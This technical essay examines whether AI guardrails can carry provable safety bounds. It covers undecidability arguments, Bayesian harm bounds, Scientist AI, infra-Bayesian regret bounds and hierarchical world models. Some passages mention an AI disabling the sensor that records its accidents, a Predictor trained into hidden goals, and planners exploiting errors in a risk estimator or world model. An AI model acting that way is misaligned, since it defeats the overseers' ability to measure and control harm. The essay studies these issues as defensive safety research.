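Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only replaces the original problem with that of convincing others that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather developers spent the time listing specific dangers and asking whether each is a real problem. The two approaches overlap, because listing dangers also requires beliefs about what causes harm. With a formal model, however, a verifier can check far more combinations of events than a person can.

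Every method relies on assumptions, but some rely on far fewer than others. Suppose the hospital replaces its robot with one that weighs 20 kg, has a soft bumper and cannot move faster than 0.3 m per second. Its energy of motion is then at most 0.9 joules, about the same as that of a small apple falling from a table. If the safety specification allows collisions of up to that energy, the robot meets it without predicting where anyone will walk. The proof relies on the robot's weight and top speed, which engineers can check in an afternoon.

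Dalrymple and colleagues could fairly say that this is also a world model, only a very small one. That argument supports using the smallest model that is enough for the specification, but it does not show that anyone can certify a large general-purpose model.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that verified AI is mathematically impossible. They usually start from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

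The proof turns any computation *C* into a program that first runs *C* and then, if *C* finishes, does something unsafe. The program is safe exactly when *C* never finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

An imperfect checker can still be useful if it approves a program when it finds a proof of safety and rejects it otherwise. As long as its assumptions hold, such a checker never approves an unsafe program. Rice's theorem implies that it must also reject some safe programs if it always gives an answer, but the theorem does not establish how often this will happen with the programs that engineers want to use.

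A guardrail also has an easier task than the one in Rice's theorem, because it checks a single plan with a fixed number of steps. A computer needs only 20 rounds of simple arithmetic to find where the cart can be after 20 steps. Suppose the cart must not reach a door 12 m away during that time. The model with 10 cm intervals rejects the plan because its range extends to 12.1 m. This is a mistake, since the cart cannot get that far, but a safe one. With 1 cm intervals, which take a little more computing, the range ends at 11.01 m and the plan passes.

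### A claim that general AI cannot be certified

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) extends the argument from Rice's theorem. It claims that no algorithm can certify a highly capable general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", where "completely" means approving every safe system and "tractably" means finishing in a reasonable time. The claim therefore does not rule out a verifier that sometimes rejects safe systems.

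The preprint also addresses the objection that real computers are finite. It grants that a verifier can in principle check any one finite system exhaustively, but uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to show that no algorithm can certify a property for finite systems of every size. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a certificate for one robot, or for a few hundred of the same design, which is what a hospital needs.

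Checking even one finite system may take far too long, which is a more serious practical obstacle, but the preprint overstates it. It assumes that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast solution, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It concludes that the hardest cases take exponential time. This doesn't follow, because a running time can grow faster than any fixed power but slower than exponentially. A result about the hardest cases also doesn't show that a machine designed for easy checking is one of them.

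Gumbau Mezquita then considers AI systems that rewrite their own programs. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will leave its safety status the same. From this he concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after the next change.

This conclusion does not follow, and the preprint's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The modification replaces the program with one that answers at most one input, the number 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The original theorem still holds because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and the difficulty lies in deciding whether those programs are safe.

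A system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate if its designer limits which changes are possible. For example, if a robot may rewrite its route planner but not the separate circuit that limits its speed, it can go on improving its routes indefinitely, and the proof of its top speed remains valid. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Later in the preprint, he accepts that his theorem may not apply when designers restrict self-modification in this way, and says that the restriction reduces the system's ability to improve itself.

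His last main theorem concerns verifiers that observe a system's behavior on a limited set of inputs. For any such verifier that approves whenever it finds no fault, he constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. The theorem is a sound warning about relying on tests, but it does not apply to a verifier that analyzes the program itself. For example, if the program's last instruction sets the speed to the smaller of the requested speed and 1 m per second, a short proof shows that the commanded speed never exceeds 1 m per second for any of the infinitely many possible requests.

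A verifier's approvals can be trustworthy even if many of its rejections are mistaken, just as a smoke alarm's silence is good evidence that there is no fire even if the alarm sometimes goes off when someone makes toast. The preprint confuses wrongful rejections with wrongful approvals when it dismisses verifiers that reject systems without having seen a fault, on the grounds that they do not add trust. It later discusses systems that have to supply a proof before they act, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. It says that the check can be fast, and that the system will be unable to take some safe actions because their proofs are too long.

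## Bounds from probability over many candidate models

Physical law doesn't determine facts such as what is behind a closed door, so developers have to infer them from data. In the standard Bayesian approach, the software keeps many candidate models, called theories, gives each a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the evidence, and calculates the risk of a plan from all of them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, uses such weights to examine whether methods based on machine learning could make an AI provably unlikely to take a harmful action.

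### Three theories about a door

Suppose the hospital robot plans to pass a closed side door at full speed, and its software has three theories about the door.

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the plan harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | 0.90 | 0.000001 |
| Staff use the door now and then | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| A shift is ending and staff are about to come out | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The weighted average of these chances is about 0.005, or 1 in 200. The shift-change theory contributes 98% of it, although it has only 1% of the weight. The worst case is 0.5. A guardrail that allows a 1% risk would accept the plan if it used the average and reject it if it used the worst case.

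If the weights are right, the average gives the correct risk over a long run of such doors. But in the one case in a hundred when a shift is ending, the risk is 100 times higher than the average. Using the worst case would cover that case, but it would also stop the robot at almost every door, because there is nearly always some theory in which people are about to come out.

The weights change with the evidence. Suppose the robot's microphone picks up voices behind the door, an event with probability 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9 under the three theories respectively. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by its probability for the event. All three products are 0.009, so each theory has a weight of one third after rescaling, and the average risk rises to about 17%.

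Now suppose all three theories are wrong because a fire alarm has just gone off on the other side, and the real chance of harm is 0.8. Then neither 0.005 nor 0.5 is a bound on the risk, and no reweighting of the three theories can produce one. The theorems in the next two subsections assume that the true description of the world is among the candidates, which is called realizability.

### Independent observations

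Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a limit on risk that is safer than the average and less restrictive than the worst case. If one of the candidate theories is right but nobody knows which, the highest risk that any of them predicts is a safe limit. If some theories are much less credible than others, it makes sense to take that into account.

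The simpler theorem covers independent observations from one unchanging source. The software multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts. The limit is the chance of harm predicted by the theory with the largest product. In the door example, the shift-change theory has the largest product (0.005), so the limit is 0.5. If later evidence reduced that theory's weight to 0.0001, its product would fall to 0.00005. The occasional-use theory would then have the largest product, about 0.00009, and the limit would fall to 0.001.

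According to the theorem, this limit is never below the true chance of harm after some number of observations *N*. With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other. A theory that gives a smaller chance of harm than the true one then also has a smaller weight, so it cannot have the largest product of the two. Besides realizability and independence, the theorem assumes that the theories can be numbered in a list, that the true one starts with nonzero weight, and that no two make identical predictions about the observations.

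The theorem does not give *N*, which is a problem for a certificate. *N* depends on how differently the theories predict the data. If the door opens on 2% of trips and a rival theory puts this at 1%, it takes about 1,800 trips on average before the evidence favours the truth by 1,000 to 1. If two theories differ only over whether an action causes an accident once in 100,000 times or once in a million, reaching the same odds takes about 490,000 observations, which is more than the 300,000 failure-free trials that a direct test would need.

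The Bayesian method does better when a theory links a rare event to common ones. A theory of braking that has predicted hundreds of ordinary stops also predicts the rare emergency stop, and a rival theory that is wrong about emergencies may already have failed on the ordinary stops.

### Observations that depend on one another

A robot's observations are not independent, because where it goes next depends on what it has just seen. Bengio and colleagues prove a general theorem that does not assume independence. It builds on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight will never drop below 0.005, however long the robot runs.

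They explain this by treating 1 divided by the true theory's weight as a share price. When the true theory generates the data, this price does not rise on average. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a trader could make a profit on average by buying now and selling if it did, which is impossible when the price does not rise on average.

The software can therefore keep every theory with a reasonable weight and use the highest chance of harm among them as its limit. It sorts the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the software never discards the true theory, so the limit is valid.

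At the door, with α = 0.005, the software keeps all three theories and the limit is 0.5. With α = 0.05, it drops the shift-change theory and the limit is 0.001. With α = 0.2, it keeps only the locked-door theory and the limit is 0.000001. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires the true theory to have a starting weight above 0.1 if α = 0.005. The two larger values of α would require a starting weight above 1, which is impossible, so the theorem can support only the limit of 0.5.

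In a large world model, the true theory may start with very little weight. A common choice is to halve the starting weight for every extra bit in a theory's description, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. Evidence can overcome even this, because each observation multiplies the theories' relative weights. At the same starting weight, and if the observations are independent, the robot can discard the 1% theory of the door after about 180,000 trips. For the two theories about rare accidents, it needs about 50 million. The harder problem is that the developer has to state a lower limit for the true theory's starting weight, which amounts to knowing how long a true description of the hospital would be.

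The theorem's one great advantage over a test is that its limit holds at all times and for all actions at once, so it still holds for a plan the planner picked from 9,000 candidates. The failure probability δ also applies once to the robot's whole working life, whereas the conformal guarantees allowed a new chance of failure with each plan.

It also offers some protection against a robot that interferes with the record of its accidents. Suppose the robot learns about collisions from a sensor in its bumper. One theory predicts when collisions happen, and another predicts when the sensor registers them. As long as the sensor works, no observation can distinguish the two theories, but with a small enough α, the software very probably keeps both. If disabling the sensor is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can reject a plan that would disable it, even if the sensor has never been disabled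 before.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determined which features added to the reward. There were 1,024 possible patterns, and the software initially gave equal weight to each. The reward also varied at random. If it exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best option in a typical game, so the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 rounds each.

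For comparison, a guardrail with access to the hidden pattern had almost no explosions when the permitted risk per action was small, but many when it was 10%. Explosions are likely at that level even with perfect knowledge, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A guardrail that used the weighted average had no explosions at small permitted risks and frequent ones at larger permitted risks.

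The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

Since each pattern starts with a weight of about 0.001, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. For large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. So the player could do very little at the settings with a guarantee, even in a toy world where the list certainly included the true theory and a computer could check every theory. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce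 it.

### When the true theory is missing

Bayesian updating may never settle on one theory if the true theory is not among the candidates, as an example in the appendix of the same paper shows. Suppose that the door has a 50% chance of opening on each trip, but the software has only two theories, one that it opens on 70% of trips and one that it opens on 30%. Each opening multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each trip without an opening divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 trips, one outcome could easily lead the other by 100, which would put the odds at more than 10³⁶ to 1 in favour of a wrong theory. If the trips continued forever, the odds would swing from one extreme to the other infinitely often.

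When one theory on a short list is closest to the truth and the observations are independent, the weight gathers on that theory. But closeness is measured over all the data, and rare accidents make up very little of it. A theory that badly underestimates the danger of emergencies can therefore receive more weight than one that is right about them, because it predicts ordinary days slightly better.

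With richer sets of theories, the weight may not even go to the closest one. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017) by using Bayesian updating to fit curves to simulated data. Their candidate models all assumed that the random noise was equally large everywhere, but in the data it varied from point to point. As the data grew, the weight moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted worse. This happened because a mixture of bad models can predict better than any single good one, and updating gives weight to the members of that mixture. Their repair raises each theory's probability for the data to a power below 1, chosen from the data, which slows the learning. It worked well in their examples, but it does not give an upper limit on harm.

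### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger plan is a system called Scientist AI, which he and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would predict the world without having goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems that do act. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since published a formal argument for Scientist AI's safety. The press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the central result as an argument that, under clearly stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

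*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the weighted average over all theories for any question in ordinary language. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training does not reward it for what happens in the world after it answers. A guardrail then withholds any answer if the Predictor expects that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. In the door example, a rule based on the Predictor would start from the average of 0.005, whereas the 2024 theorems would start from the most pessimistic plausible theory.

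The main theorem shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training error, at whichever training error makes this share largest. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 risky turns each, which takes 10,000 misjudgements. If these were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

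Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This caveat matters because a single false belief about which replies are harmless may cause all 10,000 of the Predictor's misjudgements, in which case the probability is nearer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nobody can compute either number in the theorem directly. Bengio and colleagues note that a search for dangerous Predictors could show that their share is larger than claimed, but could not by itself certify that it is small.

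For bounding a world model's error, the theorem's scope matters more than its proof. The theorem covers hidden goals and explicitly excludes errors that come only from too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the exact Bayesian weights, not by what really happens. If those weights put the risk at the door at 0.005 and the true risk is 0.8, the Predictor can satisfy the theorem and someone may still be hurt. *AI Safety* (2026) reasonably treats Scientist AI as one component of a system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

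LawZero's paper requires realizability, meaning that a true theory is on the list of candidates. The defence is that theories can be programs of any length, and every known scientific model can be written as a program. This makes realizability plausible, but it does not help much if the true theory is so large that no computer could run it.

### Sets of distributions in place of single ones

Appel and Kosoy (2025) raise this objection in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They argue that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world is far more complex than any agent inside it. They conclude that a realistic list of theories will not contain the true one, so they change the requirements for a theory.

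In their framework, a theory assigns each action a set of probability distributions, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a world model. Such a set is called a credal set, a term that *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces to the philosopher Isaac Levi. It is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. This lets it act under Knightian uncertainty, when nobody can supply trustworthy probabilities.

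The set containing the three theories of the door and all their mixtures includes a true chance of harm of 0.3, which the original list does not. A true chance of 0.8 lies outside both. Using the set therefore weakens the requirement on the world but does not remove it. After every possible history and for every action, the real distribution of outcomes must lie within the set that at least one theory on the list allows. Within that set, the world may behave in any way, change from one moment to the next, and even react to the agent's earlier actions.

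One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour is described by a set of distributions, because it is hard to predict and may depend on how the robot has treated them. An engineer could justify a theory such as "nobody in this corridor moves faster than 3 m per second" without knowing why anyone is there. This theory is much easier to defend than the claim that some program on the list of candidates describes a person's behaviour exactly.

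Kosoy and Appel have developed this approach since 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that agents built on it do better than ordinary agents in the worst case. The theoretical guarantees are bounds on regret, the difference between a benchmark and the reward the agent collects. The benchmark is the reward that the best policy could guarantee if the agent knew which set applied, assuming the worst case within that set.

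Suppose the robot gets one point for every trip without a safety violation, and the best policy can guarantee 99.9% safe trips. If the regret over a million trips is at most 1,000 points, the robot can expect at least 998,000 safe trips. This guarantee covers outcomes, but it allows 2,000 violations, many of which may come early, while the robot is still learning which theory holds. It also depends on what the theories in the set allow. If the only true theory in the set puts no limits on what people do, the robot may get its best guaranteed result by staying in the pharmacy.

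Several theories can be true at once, which makes the framework more useful. The list might include "people move at up to 3 m per second" and the narrower theory "people also keep to the right". If both are true, low regret against each means the robot does about as well as the more favourable theory allows. If people stop keeping to the right, the guarantee from the broader theory still holds.

For tasks with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret after *T* episodes grows no faster than

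*H*√(*S*³*AT*),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound was *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the new formula is the smaller one after about 16 million episodes. It falls below one point per episode after about four billion. The framework tolerates a far wider range of worlds than the standard theory, but these figures are for a world of only 100 states, and a hospital corridor has vastly more.

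Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows with √*T*. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies computation in the simpler case of bandits. There too, the agent has to learn which credal set applies, whereas a related line of work assumes it knows the set from the start.

### What an approximation leaves out

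Ordinary Bayesian weights are also hard to compute. A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but 300 yes-or-no facts about a hospital allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. A large system therefore has to estimate the weights or the resulting probabilities, usually with a neural network. The harm bounds in the 2024 paper apply to the exact weights.

A small error in the weights can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the network overlooks the shift-change theory and is otherwise perfect. It has misplaced only 1% of the weight, but the average risk falls from 0.005 to 0.00009, and the worst case from 0.5 to 0.001. If an approximation misplaces at most a share ε of the weight, the average can be wrong by at most ε. To certify a risk of one in 100,000 with this bound, ε has to be smaller than that. The risk under the most pessimistic plausible theory has no such limit on its error,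 because missing a single theory can change it completely. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues warned that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the weights.

LawZero's paper argues that the Predictor becomes accurate as training continues. For example, it shows that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare, assuming that the network converges to the exact Bayesian answer. Even if that assumption holds, convergence alone does not bound the error left after finite training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the corrections for finite data and computing power to future work.

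They do define quantities that could fill the gap. One is the share of questions on which the network gives a confident answer that the exact calculation doesn't support, such as a risk below 0.5% when the exact weights put it above 1%. Another is a limit *d* on the difference between the two answers, which holds with a stated probability. The guardrail can use *d* as a safety margin. If the permitted risk is 1% and *d* is 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail accepts only plans whose risk the network puts below 0.6%. The robot's plan at the door, at 0.5%, passes. If *d* is 0.6 points, the threshold drops to 0.4% and the plan fails.

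Someone still has to measure *d*. The most direct method is to compare the network with an exact calculation, but this is possible only on problems as small as the bandit, and good results there do not guarantee good results on a problem 10⁸⁷ times larger. Random sampling can be used on larger problems. If the software can draw theories in exact proportion to their weights, the rule of three applies, so 300 draws have a 5% chance of missing a theory with a weight of 1%. But drawing in exact proportion is hard, and common methods can spend a long time among similar theories without reaching a very different one.

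A developer can also bound the total weight of the theories the search missed. Suppose the door opened on 20 of 1,000 trips. The theory that it opens at random on 2% of trips gives this exact record a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. An overlooked theory that predicted the outcome of every trip with certainty would give it a probability of 1. So to show that overlooked theories have less than about 1% of the final weight, the developer must show that their combined starting weight was below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, even if the 2% theory started with nearly all the rest. This limit could be higher if no overlooked theory could have predicted the openings so well, but someone would have to prove that for the theories in question.

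With exact weights on the candidate models, the bound covers every action at once. It no longer does when a neural network approximates those weights, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The developer may have to go back to testing the planner's final choices, and the bound would then come from that test rather than from the theorem.

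## Bounds from coarser models at several levels

Exact Bayesian weights and formal proofs both become unmanageable when a model has too many states. One remedy is to plan with a coarser model, which has fewer states and takes longer steps. The hospital robot might first plan to take the lift to the third floor and go to the ward, and only then work out how to steer along each corridor. The coarse plan requires a handful of predictions instead of a thousand, so it has fewer chances to go wrong.

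### LeCun's hierarchy

In his 2026 slides, LeCun illustrates the idea with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level measures the remaining distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of reaching the airport. The level below measures the distance to the airport and plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Each level has its own world model and its own guardrails.

The lower levels predict details over short times, and the higher levels predict abstract states over long times. LeCun writes that higher levels "can make accurate long-term predictions, but with fewer details". Much of science works this way. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder from its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

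In LeCun's model, training removes irrelevant and unpredictable details from the representation, so the model never has to predict them. An extra input at each level represents the remaining uncertainty, such as the traffic on the way to the airport, and each value of this input produces a different prediction.

He does not show that unpredictable details are irrelevant to safety. Nobody can predict when a nurse will step out of a side door, yet the guardrail has to allow for it. The slides also give no bound on the error of the long-term predictions, and no argument that a lower level can always reach the subgoals it receives.

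### What longer steps could gain

Suppose the trip takes 1,000 steps of half a second, and each prediction has a 0.001 chance of being wrong. By the (1 − *e*)ⁿ bound, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 63%. A coarse model might cover the same trip in ten steps of 50 seconds. If each of its predictions also has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is at most about 1%.

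This comparison assumes that a prediction 50 seconds ahead is as reliable as one half a second ahead. If the developer obtains each coarse prediction by running the fine model for 100 steps, its error can be as high as 9.5%, and ten such predictions bring the total back to 63%. Coarse predictions lower the total only if they are easier to get right. They can be easier because many errors in the details do not affect the coarse result. For example, a robot that drifts 5 cm off its line halfway along the corridor still reaches the lift.

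For the same reason, a coarse guarantee covers only what the coarse description includes. The prediction that the robot will reach the lift can be right even if the robot brushes against a nurse on the way. The 0.5 m rule therefore still needs a certificate at the fine level, where the robot has a thousand chances to break it. Coarse steps help more with quantities that change slowly, such as battery charge.

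The limit of 0.001 must also hold for every detailed state that fits the same coarse description. For example, the description "at the lift" covers both a robot with a full battery and one whose battery is nearly empty. Suppose most tests of the next coarse step start with a full battery, and the step fails in one of every 1,000 tests. If the first seven steps of a real plan run the battery down, the eighth always starts with a low battery and may fail half the time.

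### Four states and three groups

Mathematicians have worked out when several detailed states can share one description without loss. Suppose the robot is approaching a nurse and brakes. It can be in one of four states: approaching in the left half of the corridor, approaching in the right half, stopped at a safe distance, or too close. The last two states are final. The table gives the chance of each state half a second later.

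| From | Approaching, left | Approaching, right | Stopped | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching, left | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| Approaching, right | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.899 | 0.001 |

Whichever half the robot is in, it has a 10% chance of still approaching, an 89.9% chance of having stopped and a 0.1% chance of having come too close. A coarse model can therefore merge the two halves into one state, "approaching". In both this model and the four-state model, the probability that the robot eventually comes too close is 0.001/0.9, or 1 in 900.

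To state the general condition, write *P*(*t* | *s*, *a*) for the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *t*. Merging is exact if, for any two states *s* and *s*′ in the same group, every action *a* and every group *G*,

Σ *P*(*t* | *s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*t* | *s*′, *a*),

where both sums run over all states *t* in *G*. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described this kind of merging, called lumping, for systems without actions in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960).

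Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig applied the idea to planning in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2003). They also require merged states to bring the same rewards, and they call states that meet both conditions bisimilar. Their algorithm starts by separating states with different rewards. It then splits any group whose members differ in their chances of moving into any one of the groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. A best plan for the resulting small model is also a best plan for the detailed one. For a safety certificate, the algorithm can start by separating acceptable states from unacceptable ones.

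### States that are nearly alike

Exact lumping splits a group of states over small differences, such as when the right half of the corridor has a carpet and the chance of coming too close there is 0.003 instead of 0.001. Real states almost always differ a little, so developers need a version that tolerates small differences.

The coarse model can use a value in between, such as 0.002, which misplaces 0.001 of the probability in either half. If a coarse model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, for every detailed state, then any probability it gives for the next *n* steps is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The earlier bound required a limit on error after every possible history. This limit is enough because it covers every detailed state, and every history ends in one. With ε = 0.001, the error over ten coarse steps stays within the promised 1%.

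The coarse model can instead return the whole range from 0.001 to 0.003, so that the verifier can use 0.003. Givan, Sonia Leach and Dean studied planning with such ranges in 2000. A coarse model like this is a sound abstraction as long as its ranges include the true chances for every detailed state.

Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004). Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar mixes of next states. With suitable scaling, the best total rewards achievable from two states differ by at most the distance between them. A developer who merges nearby states can then calculate how much the merger may change these totals.

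Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed a version for continuous quantities, such as position and speed, in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (2007). Two systems match to within precision δ if, whatever either one does, the other can respond so that their outputs never differ by more than δ. In *Hierarchical Control System Design Using Approximate Simulation* (2009), they used a one-way version to plan with a simple model and make a complicated machine follow the plan.

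This comes very close to what LeCun's hierarchy needs. For example, the route planner could treat the robot as a point that follows commands exactly, ignoring its motors and weight. If a proof shows that the steering always keeps the real robot within 0.1 m of that point, any plan that is safe for the point with an extra 0.1 m of clearance is safe for the robot.

All these methods, however, start from a trusted detailed model or its equations, and a video model of a hospital corridor has neither. A general physical limit can take their place, but it weakens as the steps get longer. If nobody moves faster than 3 m per second, a person moves at most 1.5 m in half a second, but up to 150 m in a coarse step of 50 seconds, which may span the whole ward.

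### Certifying each level separately

A single proof that covers every level of a hierarchy may be too large to construct. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers certify each part under stated assumptions about the others, then check that the parts satisfy those assumptions.

Suppose the route planner guarantees that every subgoal is within 5 m of the robot and not behind a locked door, assuming its map is up to date. The steering software guarantees that the robot either comes within 0.2 m of such a subgoal or stops safely, assuming the brakes can stop it within 17 cm. The brakes guarantee this at 1 m per second, assuming a friction coefficient of at least 0.3. The planner and brakes guarantee what the steering software assumes, so the combined certificate doesn't need those assumptions. It still depends on the map being up to date and the friction being high enough, which no part guarantees.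 If each part breaks its guarantee on at most one trip in 100,000, the whole system fails on at most three in 100,000.

Such an argument can be circular. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each keeps to its lane if the other does. Both could still leave their lanes at once. The argument is valid if both start in their lanes and each stays in its lane for the next step as long as the other has stayed in its own until now. Then both are in their lanes after the first step, so also after the second, and so on.

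Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the current plan for the ARIA programme that Dalrymple had directed. The programme aims to produce a common mathematical language for combining different kinds of models, with "a library of composability results". Ammann cites earlier formally verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, including a piloted helicopter. She notes that proving software correct has scaled poorly with the software's size, and hopes that AI will change this.

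Planners in LeCun's line of work have no such contracts between levels. The lower level gets as close to its subgoal as it can. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WARP-JEPA* that a failed search at one level can produce a bad subgoal that misdirects every level below. An assume-guarantee certificate would require the lower level to reject any subgoal outside the range it covers, and the robot would stop.

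### A wet floor missing from the model

Now suppose the floor is dry in one of the two approaching states and wet in the other. When the robot brakes, its chance of coming too close is 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one. If 1% of the training runs took place on a wet floor, a coarse model that merges the two states learns a chance of about 0.003, but the true chance on a wet floor is about 67 times that.

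Testers can detect this by sorting the coarse model's errors by floor condition, since the errors will cluster on wet floors. But they can sort only by facts they have recorded, and they may not think to record whether the floor is wet until a robot slides.

Training a network to predict well can cause such omissions. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues (2026) built a hierarchy in which each level learns its own representation. One of their simulated environments had four rooms, an agent, and a dot that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. They trained small separate networks to recover both positions from each level's representation. The agent's position was easy to recover at every level, but the dot's became harder at higher levels.

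That was a good result in their environment because the dot could not collide with the agent. A nurse also moves independently of the robot and is hard to predict, but the robot can collide with her.

One of Zhang and colleagues' theorems explains why training has this effect. If a representation retains something partly unpredictable, its average prediction error cannot fall below a certain amount, so discarding that information can reduce the error. In the extreme case, the representation contains only the unchanging background, and a model that always predicts "no change" has zero error but is useless for planning. Something close to this happened when Zhang and colleagues trained a network on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm videos with many different backgrounds. The network represented the scene but lost track of the arm, and its plans were worthless. A low prediction error can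 therefore mean that a model has left out whatever was hard to predict.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer which action connects two successive states. The network then has to represent the arm, but it doesn't have to represent objects that the action does not affect. They cite an earlier experiment by Sobal and colleagues in which a network trained this way had an error of 0.035 when locating a dot that the agent controlled. Its error for a stationary dot was 0.272, worse than the 0.235 from guessing. A hospital robot that couldn't locate a parked trolley would be dangerous.

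The data also affect what a higher level discards. In three environments where the fastest quantities changed at least three times as fast as the slowest, the second level lost much of the information about the fast ones. In three manipulation datasets where the quantities changed at similar speeds, it discarded little. A developer therefore has to check what each level has retained.

### Close in the representation, far apart in the corridor

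These planners score a plan by the distance between two lists of numbers, one representing the predicted final state and the other the goal. To get a bound in metres, the developer needs a conversion factor that holds for every pair of states.

If the predicted list is always within 0.1 of the true one, and each unit of difference between lists corresponds to at most 2 m in the corridor, the physical error is at most 0.2 m. But if two states have lists that differ by only 0.01 while the nurse's position differs by 1.5 m, the factor must be at least 150 m per unit, and the bound grows to at least 15 m. If the lists are identical while the positions still differ, no factor gives a valid bound.

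Testers can search their recordings for such pairs. The fault may also show in planning, when the predicted distance to the goal shrinks but the results do not improve. Li and colleagues observed this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They compared two ways of planning with learned world models. One repeatedly adjusted each plan to reduce the predicted squared distance to the goal. It reached an average distance of 16.9 by that measure and succeeded in 42% of cases. The other used a network trained partly to imitate recorded behaviour. Its predicted squared distance was 73.7, but it succeeded in 48% of cases.

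Li and colleagues suggest that the first planner exploited errors in the model's predictions, so misleading distances may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues found that distances can mislead even without prediction errors. They measured how far each real frame in recordings of successful demonstrations was from the goal in the representation, and the distance sometimes stalled or rose as the demonstration progressed.

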